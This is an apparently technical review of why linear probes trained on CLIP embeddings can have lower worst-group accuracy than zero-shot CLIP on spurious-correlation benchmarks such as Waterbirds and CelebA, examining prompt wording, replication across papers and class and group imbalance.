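The 27.0% in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* must be the accuracy on blond women. Accuracy that low on either non-blond group would keep the average below 73%, well short of the reported 85.9%. It can't be the accuracy on blond men either, because 48 correct answers give 26.7% and 49 give 27.2%. The probe's 28.3% is for blond men, so its closeness to the zero-shot 27.0% doesn't show whether the probe lost accuracy on that group. Missing nearly three in four blond women is odd for a zero-shot classifier, which is a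 reason to distrust this baseline. For ResNet-50, the 55.0% must also be for a blond group, but it could be either the men or the women.

On Waterbirds, the linear probe and zero-shot CLIP probably have the same worst group, waterbirds on land. The best evidence for zero-shot CLIP comes from *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024), which tests it after removing some background information from the image embeddings. The paper gives ten zero-shot worst-group accuracies to two decimals, and each matches a whole number of correct images out of 642. For example, 17.45% is 112 of 642. The test set has 642 waterbirds on each background, and only about one figure in sixteen would match that group size by chance. If the paper's average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training set, six of the ten averages are too high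 for the worst group to be waterbirds on water. The Waterbirds figures in the table from Zhang and Ré and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* also fit a group of 642, but they are given to one decimal, and about two in three such figures would fit by chance.

The probe's worst group appears to be waterbirds on land. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* defines the worst group as the one with the lowest validation accuracy under ordinary training, and reports that several methods found 46.4%, 78.6% and 80.4% of that group's training images with ResNet-50. These percentages match 26, 44 and 45 of 56 images, and the training set has 56 waterbirds on land. The other small group, landbirds on water, has 184 images, and no whole number of them gives 78.6%.

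### How similar prompts can give different results

The large disagreement on CelebA occurred with very similar prompts. Zhang and Ré give the example "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." *Project-Probe-Aggregate* uses "a photo of a celebrity with {class}." and fills in "blond hair" or "non-blond hair". The blond prompts differ only in a capital letter, yet the worst-group accuracies with ViT-L/14 are 35 points apart.

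The prompt for the other class could explain this. Zhang and Ré's preprint gives only the blond prompt as an example, so their second prompt may have been worded differently. Both prompts matter equally to the classifier's direction, d = w_blond − w_other. If ū is the mean embedding of all the images, an image's score is

d · u = d · ū + d · (u − ū)

The first term is the same for every image, so it acts like an intercept, but training doesn't set it. Rewording either prompt changes this term and can make the classifier predict "blond" more or less often for everyone.

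The published averages fit this account. With ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré's classifier labelled at least 26% of non-blond people blond. Given the errors on blond women in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, the corresponding figure there is at most 6%. With ResNet-50, the figure is at least 17% for Zhang and Ré and at most 14% for *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. With the prompts in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, CLIP made fewer false "blond" predictions but missed many more blond people, which raised average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy. Linear probing has the same effects, but here they came from the wording of the prompts alone.

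On Living-17, wording may have had an even larger effect. Zhang and Ré used "This is a picture of a [class_name]." and measured worst-group accuracies of 6.0% with ResNet-50 and 4.0% with ViT-L/14. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* uses "a photo of a {class}." and reports 38.0% and 48.0%. Against these higher baselines, the probe's gain shrinks from 47.3 to 15.3 points with ResNet-50 and from 80.0 to 36.0 with ViT-L/14. The class names or test images may also have differed, so the template may not account for all of the change.

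### Choosing a prompt without group labels

Zhang and Ré kept the prompt template with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This requires a class label and a group label for every validation image, so a user without group labels could not select a template this way. Their zero-shot baseline therefore uses supervision, even though no weights were trained.

This selection did not produce especially high baselines, although it should favour the zero-shot classifier and so exaggerate the probe's drop. With ViT-L/14, a random template from Ye and colleagues' list beat Zhang and Ré's selected one by an average of 13.9 points on Waterbirds and 18.3 on CelebA. Zhang and Ré's candidates may have been poor. The preprint also lists only one template per dataset for all CLIP encoders, which may suit some encoders better than others. Small validation groups also make the selection noisy.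 Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of 4.3 points.

Averaging many prompt templates avoids having to choose one, but it doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, averaging 80 templates gave higher average accuracy than using a random template (93.2% vs. 92.1%) but lower worst-group accuracy (33.3% vs. 39.6%).

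Ye and colleagues propose a way to choose without any labels. For each image v and template j, they compute a separation score, the difference between the highest and the lowest cosine similarity over the classes:

σ_j = max_i cos(v, u_i) − min_i cos(v, u_i)

where u_i is the text embedding of class i under that template. They then classify the image with the template that has the highest score. With ViT-L/14, this gave worst-group accuracies of 47.8% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, both higher than any ViT-L/14 baseline in the table. With ResNet-50 it reached 77.5% on CelebA but only 41.3% on Waterbirds, less than a random template or the average of all 80.

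The reasoning behind the score is weaker than most of the results. Ye and colleagues argue that when a template ties a class to a background, the class probabilities move close together, so a wide separation should indicate a better template. But their proof that such a tie causes errors assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero, which would make the separation wide. A template can therefore get a high score by strongly favoring the wrong class. The score has better support from tests on CelebA, where templates with higher scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models they tested.

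### Prompts that name the group

A prompt can include the spurious attribute if that attribute is known. For Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré used prompts such as "a waterbird on a land background". *Project-Probe-Aggregate* used "a type of bird, a photo of a {class} on {group}." for Waterbirds and "a photo of a celebrity, a {group} with {class}." for CelebA, where the group is "man" or "woman". The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, when group prompts replaced class prompts in each paper.

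| Source | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | +19.3 | +1.7 | −3.2 | +10.3 |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | −7.8 | −1.1 | −1.6 | +39.9 |
| *Clarify* | – | −16.9 | – | −5.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | +3.4 | – | +0.5 | – |

Naming the group in the prompt has no consistent effect, since every column of the table has both gains and losses. The gain of 39.9 points raises the weak baseline from 27.0% to 66.9%, which is in line with the other papers and leaves the probe 38.6 points below zero-shot. The largest loss is for ALIGN, another image-text model, which fell from 50.3% to 5.8% on Waterbirds in *Clarify*.

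The inconsistency may be partly because "group prompt" covers many wordings. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses five sentences for each Waterbirds group, generated with GPT-4 for an earlier paper, including "A photo of a landbird in forest" and "A photo of a waterbird in lake". The prompts are also combined in different ways. Kim and colleagues average the text embeddings of each class's prompts and compare the image with the two averages. One could also compare the image with all four group prompts and choose the class of the nearest, which can give a different answer.

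The wording of the Waterbirds prompts may be a problem. The two prompts that matter for birds on mismatched backgrounds, "a waterbird on land" and "a landbird on water", contain nearly the same words. A text encoder that is poor at tracking which words describe the bird and which describe the background would give them similar embeddings.

### Does zero-shot CLIP rely on the background?

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on Waterbirds, so its low accuracy on waterbirds on land must have a cause other than training on that dataset. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is the pretraining data, because if most photographs captioned "landbird" also show land, training may pull the caption's embedding towards land backgrounds. They don't measure how often this happens. The class names could also contribute, since "waterbird" contains the word "water".

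Kim and colleagues provide a more direct test with a method called Bias-to-Text (B2T). They took images that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had misclassified, generated captions for them and extracted common keywords. They then scored each keyword a by

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

where sim is the average cosine similarity in CLIP between the keyword and the images that the network got wrong or right. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" −0.09. For blond people, "man" scored 1.06.

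They then added keywords to zero-shot CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest", pairing each keyword with both class names. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, keywords with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, and those with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. On CelebA, keywords with positive scores raised it from 76.2% to 80.0%, and those with negative scores lowered it to 72.9%.

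The Waterbirds gain is much larger than sampling error, and the image embeddings did not change, so the gain must come from the text prompts. It probably occurs because "a photo of a waterbird" implies a water background, and averaging over prompts with explicit backgrounds weakens that implication. Using more prompts can't be the whole explanation, because adding the other keywords made the results worse. The method needs class labels to find the misclassified images, so the improved classifier is no longer fully zero-shot.

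*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* changes the image embeddings instead. It removes each embedding's component along a vector that represents a background. The vector can come from text or a photograph of a landscape. The table shows zero-shot results on Waterbirds for several sources of this vector, again with worst-group accuracy first.

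| Source of the background vector | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the broad background (land or water) | 17.45 / 86.31 | 26.64 / 92.07 |
| Text for the specific background (such as forest or lake) | 46.57 / 89.43 | 44.24 / 93.09 |
| Random landscape photograph | 42.68 / 90.56 | 48.29 / 90.65 |
| Random photograph of the same specific background | 57.94 / 87.51 | 71.34 / 81.68 |

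The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Both remove a vector derived from a landscape photograph, but only the last row matches the photograph to the background behind the bird. Matching raised worst-group accuracy by 15.3 points with the ViT and 23.1 with the ResNet, which is good evidence that background information in the embedding had been causing errors. It also lowered average accuracy, by 3.1 and 9.0 points. The averages appear to use the training proportions, in which 95% of birds are on their usual background, so the same information had also helped the classifier get many of them right.

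## Do later studies find the same drop?

Later studies also find a drop on CelebA. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (*FairerCLIP*, 2024) and Setlur, Garg and colleagues (*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, 2024) trained their own probes. In all three of their CelebA comparisons, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 23 to 63 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's. On Waterbirds, whether the probe does worse again depends on the encoder. On two other benchmarks, the probe did worse in three comparisons and better in one, but the test groups were small.

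### Which figures are new?

Results tables often include numbers from earlier papers, so two papers may agree only because one copied the other. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* apparently reuses Zhang and Ré's probe results for Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17. Many of its other baseline results match, after rounding, a table in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues).

Its probe results on two other benchmarks, MetaShift and BAR, probably come from its own experiments, since Zhang and Ré used neither benchmark and You and colleagues report different ERM results for MetaShift.

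Dehdashtian and colleagues clearly trained their own probes. The probe accuracies differ from Zhang and Ré's in all four settings, and the paper gives training times for the ViT-L/14 probes (157 seconds on Waterbirds and 2,437 on CelebA). Their zero-shot figures may come from the paper that introduced Orth-Cali, a method that corrects the text embeddings. The same table lists exactly the Orth-Cali numbers that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* gives, and both papers probably took those from the original Orth-Cali paper.

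The table lists worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent. It omits the six comparisons that use probe results copied from Zhang and Ré.

| Study | Encoder | Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change, worst group | Probe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CelebA | 75.9 / 82.3 | 13.1 / 94.8 | −62.8 | new |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 72.8 / 87.6 | 30.4 / 94.6 | −42.4 | new |
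| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 77.7 / 81.1 | 54.8 / 95.0 | −22.9 | new |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 39.6 / 77.3 | 13.2 / 94.6 | −26.4 | new |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 45.3 / 84.4 | 65.4 / 97.7 | +20.1 | new |
| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 59.4 / 92.0 | 70.7 / 98.8 | +11.3 | new |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 86.2 / 95.4 | 75.4 / 94.4 | −10.8 | probably new |
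| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 93.2 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 96.7 | −8.6 | probably new |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ResNet-50 | BAR | 74.4 / – | 54.9 / – | −19.5 | probably new |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ViT-L/14 | BAR | 81.7 / – | 89.0 / – | +7.3 | probably new |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ResNet-101 | Waterbirds | 33.6 / 90.0 | 62.9 / 96.5 | +29.3 | unclear |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 47.0 / 88.8 | 56.8 / 95.6 | +9.8 | unclear |
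| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 34.0 / 88.1 | 66.5 / 96.4 | +32.5 | unclear |

Dehdashtian and colleagues' Waterbirds averages probably use two different weightings. Their zero-shot averages are low enough to be plain averages over the test images, but the ResNet-50 probe's 94.6%, like Zhang and Ré's 93.5%, is too high to be a plain average. The apparent gains in average accuracy on Waterbirds, 17.3 and 13.3 points, are therefore unreliable, but the weighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy.

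### Reruns on CelebA and Waterbirds

Dehdashtian and colleagues' linear probes have similar worst-group accuracy to Zhang and Ré's. On CelebA, theirs reach 13.1% with ResNet-50 and 30.4% with ViT-L/14, compared with Zhang and Ré's 11.9% and 28.3%. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the figures are 65.4% and 65.9%. The largest difference is on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, 13.2% compared with 7.9%, but both probes misclassify more than 85% of the worst group. An error in one team's code is therefore unlikely to explain the drops.

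In their rerun, Dehdashtian and colleagues follow Zhang and Ré's experimental settings and use group labels in the validation set to tune and select models. They give implementation details only for their own method, so the probe's optimiser, starting weights and class weighting are unknown.

Setlur and colleagues found a smaller drop on CelebA because their probe reached 54.8% on the worst group, compared with about 30% for the other ViT-L/14 probes. Its average accuracy was also slightly higher. The way a probe is trained can evidently change the drop a great deal, but their main text describes the probe only as a linear head on fixed features. It gives no optimiser, starting weights, class weighting or selection rule, so the reason for the better result is unclear. The drop also depends on the zero-shot prompt. When they added an instruction to ignore the spurious attribute, zero-shot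 worst-group accuracy rose from 77.7% to 86.7%, which would make the drop 31.9 points.

Two parts of their description are confusing. They call the encoder L/14 in one place and L/16 in another, but OpenAI released no L/16 version of CLIP, so they probably used L/14. They also describe the CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute, but their numbers better fit the usual task of predicting hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute. Zero-shot CLIP recognised what they call the label in 81.1% of images and what they call the confounder in 99.2%, and gender is much easier to recognise than hair colour. The probe's average accuracy of 95.0% is also typical of probes for blond hair.

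A study by You and colleagues provides related evidence, though its ERM baseline is apparently not a linear probe in the usual sense. They describe training CLIP's projection head, the last layer of the image encoder, which produces the embedding. The baseline's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 52.8% with ResNet-50 (95 of the 180 blond men) and 23.3% with a ViT (42 of the 180). The ViT is probably ViT-L/14, since *Project-Probe-Aggregate* lists other results from the same table under that name.

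They report no zero-shot results, but both figures are lower than every published zero-shot figure discussed so far for these encoders on CelebA. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, their baseline reached 45.6%, which is within the range of published zero-shot results and far above both ResNet-50 probes.

### Does the drop survive another way of training a linear classifier?

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* also reports results for CoOp trained with ordinary ERM, which are a useful check on the probe results that appear in both that paper and Zhang and Ré. CoOp replaces the words around the class name in a prompt with trainable vectors, and the text encoder turns each class's prompt into that class's weight vector. The result is still a linear classifier on the frozen image embeddings, but training adjusts the prompt vectors instead of adjusting the classifier's weights directly.

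| ResNet-50, ERM training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 75.4 / 94.4 |
| CoOp | 61.7 / 96.2 | 35.0 / 94.8 | 75.4 / 92.8 |

On Waterbirds, CoOp beats the probe by 53.8 points on the worst group and by 2.7 points on average. The embeddings therefore allow a linear boundary that is better on both measures, and training with only class labels can find it. This suggests that the Waterbirds drop with ResNet-50 comes mostly from a poorly fitted probe. The rerun by Dehdashtian and colleagues supports this, since their probe still averages 94.6%, slightly below the 95.0% that a classifier would get from the background alone.

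On CelebA, by contrast, CoOp with ResNet-50 has higher worst-group accuracy than the probe, but it is still 20 points below the lowest published zero-shot figure for that model and more than 30 below all the others. Its average accuracy is almost the same as the probe's. With ViT-L/14, CoOp's worst-group accuracy is 26.7%, slightly lower than the probe's. The drop on CelebA therefore appears with two quite different ways of fitting a linear classifier to class labels.

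### Which encoders show a drop on Waterbirds?

On Waterbirds, a probe has lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP for only one of five CLIP encoders, ResNet-50. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports that the probe's worst-group accuracy is higher by 29.3 points for ResNet-101, 9.8 for ViT-B/32 and 32.5 for ViT-B/16. Its zero-shot figures for these three encoders match Zhang and Ré's, so its probe figures may also be theirs and cannot safely be counted as replications.

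These probes help separate the effects of size and architecture, which a comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-L/14 cannot do. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and its probe reached 62.9% on the worst group, so a rise on Waterbirds doesn't require a transformer.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also measured how strongly the Waterbirds embeddings depend on the bird type and on the background. Their main measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is near zero when two variables are independent and grows as they become more dependent. It was 0.142 for bird type and 0.382 for background with ResNet-50, and 0.185 and 0.239 with ViT-L/14. ResNet-50 embeddings seem to carry less information about the bird and more about the background than ViT-L/14 embeddings do, which would make a probe more likely to rely on the background.

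The evidence is only suggestive, because this measure depends on how distances in the embedding space are scaled. ResNet-50 also scores lower on a second measure of dependence for bird type (0.756 vs. 0.827), but the two encoders score almost the same for background (0.886 vs. 0.866). The embeddings also don't explain the whole drop, because CoOp did much better with the same embeddings.

### MetaShift, BAR and another CelebA attribute

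On MetaShift, the cats-and-dogs benchmark, the drops of 10.8 and 8.6 points each amount to a few photographs. The rarest group, cats outdoors, has 153 of the 1,820 training images and 65 test images. With ResNet-50, the zero-shot classifier's 86.2% means 56 of those 65 were classified correctly, and the probe's 75.4% almost certainly means 49, a difference of seven photographs.

With ViT-L/14, the two classifiers have different worst groups. Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy is 93.2%, which matches 178 correct out of the 191 dogs indoors but no whole number out of the 65 cats outdoors. Its accuracy on cats outdoors must be at least as high, so it classified at least 61 of the 65 correctly. The probe classified 55 correctly, at least six fewer.

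At 80% accuracy, the standard error for a group of 65 examples is about 5 points, so neither drop is convincing by itself. The ERM baselines of You and colleagues provide some support for a drop. Their MetaShift accuracies of 73.9% and 89.2% are consistent with 48 and 58 correct out of 65, which are also lower than the zero-shot counts.

BAR contains photographs of six actions. In the training set, each action mostly occurs in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock walls, while the original test set shows them in other places. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* adds 5% of the test images to the training set so that it includes a few examples of each unusual combination. With ResNet-50, both worst-group accuracies match only the class "throwing", which has 82 test images. Zero-shot CLIP got 61 of them right and the probe 45, a larger and more persuasive drop than on MetaShift. With ViT-L/14, the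 zero-shot accuracy again matches only "throwing", at 67 of 82, and the probe got at least 73 right. As on Waterbirds, the probe does worse than zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50 and better with ViT-L/14.

Of the new runs, these probes have the best-documented training recipe. They start from the zero-shot weights and train for 100 epochs (passes over the training set) by stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate is 0.00001 in the first epoch, rises to 0.0002, and then falls gradually to zero. Momentum is 0.9 and weight decay is 0.00005. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with no mention of class weights. BAR has no validation set, so its probes come from the last epoch rather than the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

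This recipe should prevent a large drop on MetaShift. After one epoch at such a low learning rate, the probe should still be close to the zero-shot classifier, and the selection rule could have kept that version. The drop may have occurred because a later epoch did better on the validation images but worse on the test images, which can easily happen with groups this small. Even the first epoch may also have moved the weights further than expected at that learning rate.

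Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested a different CelebA task, recognising high cheekbones. For this task they measured the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises high cheekbones when they are present, rather than worst-group accuracy. Training a probe raised that difference from 5.8 to 19.0 points with ResNet-50 and from 2.8 to 14.0 with ViT-L/14.

These results don't show that the zero-shot classifier was fairer in any useful sense, because it was about as accurate as guessing, and guessing treats all groups alike. Its average accuracy was 50.5% with ResNet-50 and 48.8% with ViT-L/14, compared with 84.8% for the probe with both encoders.

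### Are zero-shot models no better than trained ones?

Setlur and colleagues write that under spurious correlations, foundation models (large models with broad pretraining) perform no better zero-shot or few-shot than ERM models. This seems to contradict the CelebA drop.

Their zero-shot comparison uses CLIP on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and also includes two text benchmarks, CivilComments and MNLI. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments. In MNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never".

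| Benchmark | Zero-shot, worst group / average | ERM, worst group / average | Zero-shot gap | ERM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.38 / 91.97 | 70.71 / 98.75 | 32.59 | 28.04 |
| CelebA | 77.69 / 81.11 | 54.84 / 94.96 | 3.42 | 40.12 |
| CivilComments | 59.25 / 85.75 | 61.35 / 92.42 | 26.50 | 31.07 |
| MNLI | 76.54 / 84.79 | 67.30 / 87.71 | 8.25 | 20.41 |

The conclusion, taken literally, does not match these numbers. Zero-shot classification has higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MNLI, and a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. The two classifiers use the same embeddings only on the two image benchmarks. On the text tasks, the zero-shot model is Llama 2, while the ERM classifier uses features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model.

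The few-shot part of the claim concerns language models only. Setlur and colleagues put 128 labelled examples in the prompt, which raised average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MNLI. A probe has a similar effect on CelebA, but this experiment used neither CLIP nor a trained linear classifier.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that zero-shot models are not reliably robust. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot gap is larger than the probe's. This is compatible with a drop on CelebA, because CLIP can start with a large gap on Waterbirds, which a probe partly closes, and with almost no gap on CelebA, where a probe creates one.

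Their tests of scale support the same conclusion. With larger CLIP models and more pretraining data, the zero-shot gap on Waterbirds stayed the same or widened, but linear classifiers trained to do well on every group improved on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Larger encoders apparently produce embeddings that separate the classes better in every group, but classification with class prompts does not benefit from this. Zhang and Ré's Waterbirds results for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 fit this pattern.

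Setlur and colleagues analyse a simplified model of pretraining to explain the zero-shot weakness. Each image has a label y and a spurious attribute c, both +1 or −1, which agree with probability p > 1/2. The image's core feature is noisy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ, while its spurious feature equals c exactly. Half of the captions describe the label and half describe the spurious attribute.

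In this model, the best text encoder gives "waterbird" and "water background" the same embedding, so the zero-shot bird classifier is identical to a background classifier. If σ is large enough, its error on the worst group exceeds 50%, even with unlimited pretraining data.

Real CLIP is less extreme than this. Setlur and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP identified the Waterbirds background correctly in at least 90.55% of images in every group. If the bird classifier were the same function, it would classify at most 9.45% of waterbirds on land correctly. Its actual worst-group accuracy was 59.38%, so the text encoder must separate bird type from background considerably. The model also assumes that the benchmark's correlation exists in the pretraining data. The small zero-shot gap on CelebA suggests that this assumption, or the equal embeddings that follow from it, fits hair colour and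 gender poorly. The theory does not cover how a probe trained on the embeddings would behave.

### Newer encoders and UrbanCars

All the CLIP probes in the comparisons above use encoders that OpenAI released in 2021 and early 2022. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) provides the zero-shot half of the comparison for a newer encoder, a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, which is an open reimplementation of CLIP. This encoder was trained on the LAION-2B collection of images and captions. Its zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 50.8% on Waterbirds, where its average accuracy was 77.8%, and 79.6% on CelebA, where its average was 87.3%.

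The CelebA figure is at the high end of those for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so accuracy could drop at least as far with a probe on the newer embeddings. Zawish and Davy report no probe, so it is unknown whether it would. Their CelebA evaluation may use only part of the test set, because nearly all the worst-group accuracies they list for it are multiples of 0.4%. That would fit a group of 250 images but none of the four groups in the full test set.

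They also tested UrbanCars, a benchmark for telling city cars from country cars in misleading surroundings. Zero-shot CLIP had 22.8% worst-group accuracy and 51.2% average accuracy. That average is barely better than guessing between two classes, so a probe could hardly do worse on average and might well improve the worst group too. UrbanCars would therefore be a poor test of whether training damages a good zero-shot classifier.

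One medical dataset has a probe result but no zero-shot result. Setlur and colleagues trained ERM classifiers on embeddings from MedCLIP, an image-text model for medicine, to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The spurious attribute was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and GPT-4V labelled whether one was present in 2,400 images. Average accuracy was 76.1% and worst-group accuracy was 51.8%. Unlike on CelebA, the worst group was not the rarest, so a shortage of training examples can't fully explain the probe's low accuracy on that group.

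## Does class imbalance in the training data cause the drop?

Class imbalance causes part of the drop. Training on unequal classes makes a classifier less likely to predict the rarer class, which in CelebA is "blond". But this effect is the same for every blond person, so it can't explain why a probe gets most blond women right and nearly all blond men wrong. The more important cause is that blond hair is much rarer among men than among women, and a probe can detect gender in the embedding. Most experiments that fix the drop remove both imbalances at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

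### How class frequencies enter the threshold

Call the rarer class 1 (blond people or waterbirds) and the other class 0, and let π₁ and π₀ be their shares of the training set. For an image with embedding u, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class 1:

ln[P(1|u) / P(0|u)] = ln[p(u|1) / p(u|0)] − ln(π₀/π₁)

The first term on the right measures how much more typical the image's embedding is of class 1 than of class 0. The second term depends only on the class frequencies. It is ln(138,503/24,267) = 1.74 for CelebA and ln(3,682/1,113) = 1.20 for Waterbirds.

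Cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A probe that can represent these log-odds and is trained until it reaches that minimum therefore includes the frequency term. It labels a CelebA image blond only if the embedding is at least 5.7 times as likely for a blond person as for a non-blond person.

If the probe has an unpenalized intercept, part of this holds even when the probe fits badly. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to the intercept is zero, so the average predicted probability of "blond" over the training images is exactly 14.9%. In a probe without an intercept, such as Zhang and Ré's, the product of the weights and the mean embedding can serve as the intercept.

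A zero-shot classifier learns no such term from the task data. Its threshold depends on the wording of the prompts and may be too high or too low for the task.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a classifier gives each image one score, and the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for blond people and at −1 for everyone else. The log-likelihood ratio for "blond" at score s is 2s. If the classes are the same size, the best threshold is 0, and the classifier gets 84.1% of each class right.

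With CelebA's class shares, 2s must exceed 1.74, so the threshold moves to 0.87. Average accuracy rises from 84.1% to 90.7%, but accuracy on blond people falls from 84.1% to 55.1%. For a subgroup of blond people whose scores centre on 0, accuracy falls from 50% to 19%. With Waterbirds' class shares, the threshold would be 0.60 and accuracy on such a subgroup would fall to 27%.

### How much of the CelebA drop could this explain?

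The class term raises the threshold equally for blond men and blond women, but the real probe was much less accurate on the men. With ResNet-50, it made about 1,060 errors on CelebA's 19,962 test images, about 160 of them on blond men. Even if all the other errors were on blond women, it classified at least 63% of blond women correctly, compared with 11.9% of blond men. The men's scores must therefore have been lower than the women's.

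The example also gives a rough estimate of how much the class term contributes. Matching the real probe's average accuracy of 94.7% requires class means at about ±1.38 instead of ±1, and the class term then moves the threshold by 0.63 standard deviations. The real probe classifies 11.9% of blond men correctly, which puts the average blond man 1.18 standard deviations below the threshold. Moving the threshold back by 0.63 would raise that accuracy to about 29%, compared with at least 74% for zero-shot CLIP.

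The same calculation for ViT-L/14 raises the probe's worst-group accuracy from 28.3% to about 52%, compared with at least 62.1% for zero-shot CLIP. These figures are rough because real scores may not be normally distributed or equally spread. They suggest that the class term explains a minor part of the drop with ResNet-50 and a larger part with ViT-L/14.

### Class imbalance and group imbalance

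Group imbalance has its own frequency terms. Gender is easy to detect in CLIP embeddings: Setlur and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP, itself a linear classifier, recognised it in 99.2% of CelebA images. A probe can therefore approximate a separate threshold for each gender. Using the training counts for women and men separately, the frequency term becomes

- ln(71,629/22,880) = 1.14 for women
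- ln(66,874/1,387) = 3.88 for men

The classifier with the lowest average loss would then label a man blond only if his hair were 48 times as typical of blond people as of others. For a woman, a factor of 3.1 would be enough.

The table applies these terms to the example with class means at ±1. Blond men and blond women have the same score distribution in this example, so the differences between them come only from the frequencies. The average weights each group by its share of CelebA's training data.

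| Training data | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 66.6% | 17.4% | 94.2% | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Equal classes | 90.3% | 47.3% | 75.8% | 98.1% | 86.7% |
| Equal groups | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The first row looks much like the real probe, with a high average accuracy, most blond women classified correctly and most blond men misclassified. Balancing the classes subtracts 1.74 from both terms. This helps blond men but leaves the difference between the genders at 2.73, so a class-balanced probe can still fail on blond men. Balancing the groups sets both terms to zero.

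On Waterbirds, the term is 4.13 for land backgrounds and −1.75 for water backgrounds, where waterbirds are the more common class. Balancing the classes changes these to about +2.94 and −2.94. That should make waterbirds on land easier to classify correctly, but it makes landbirds on water harder. Class balancing could raise or lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, depending on which of these two groups had lower accuracy before balancing.

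### Experiments that balance only the classes

The main experiments of this kind fine-tune whole networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they are indirect evidence about probes on CLIP embeddings. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of balancing a dataset. Subsampling discards images at random until every class or group is the size of the smallest. Upsampling keeps all the images but draws those from smaller classes or groups more often. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

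| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Equal classes, upsampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
| Equal classes, subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Equal groups, upsampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Equal groups, subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 |

Balancing classes changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by at most 3.2 points, which is about the sampling error for 180 blond men. Balancing groups improved it a little more. But ordinary ERM already reached 79.7%, compared with 45% to 48% for other ERM networks of this type, so there was little drop left to fix.

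The difference probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the settings and epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. When they made this choice without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four benchmarks, far more than the gain from class balancing.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues did not tune ERM or the reweighted networks for worst-group accuracy. Their ResNet-50 started from a much lower baseline, about 44% on CelebA's worst group with ordinary ERM. Weighting the loss by class size gave 46%, and weighting it by group size gave 49%. Keeping the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy raised the two weighted results to 77% and 84%.

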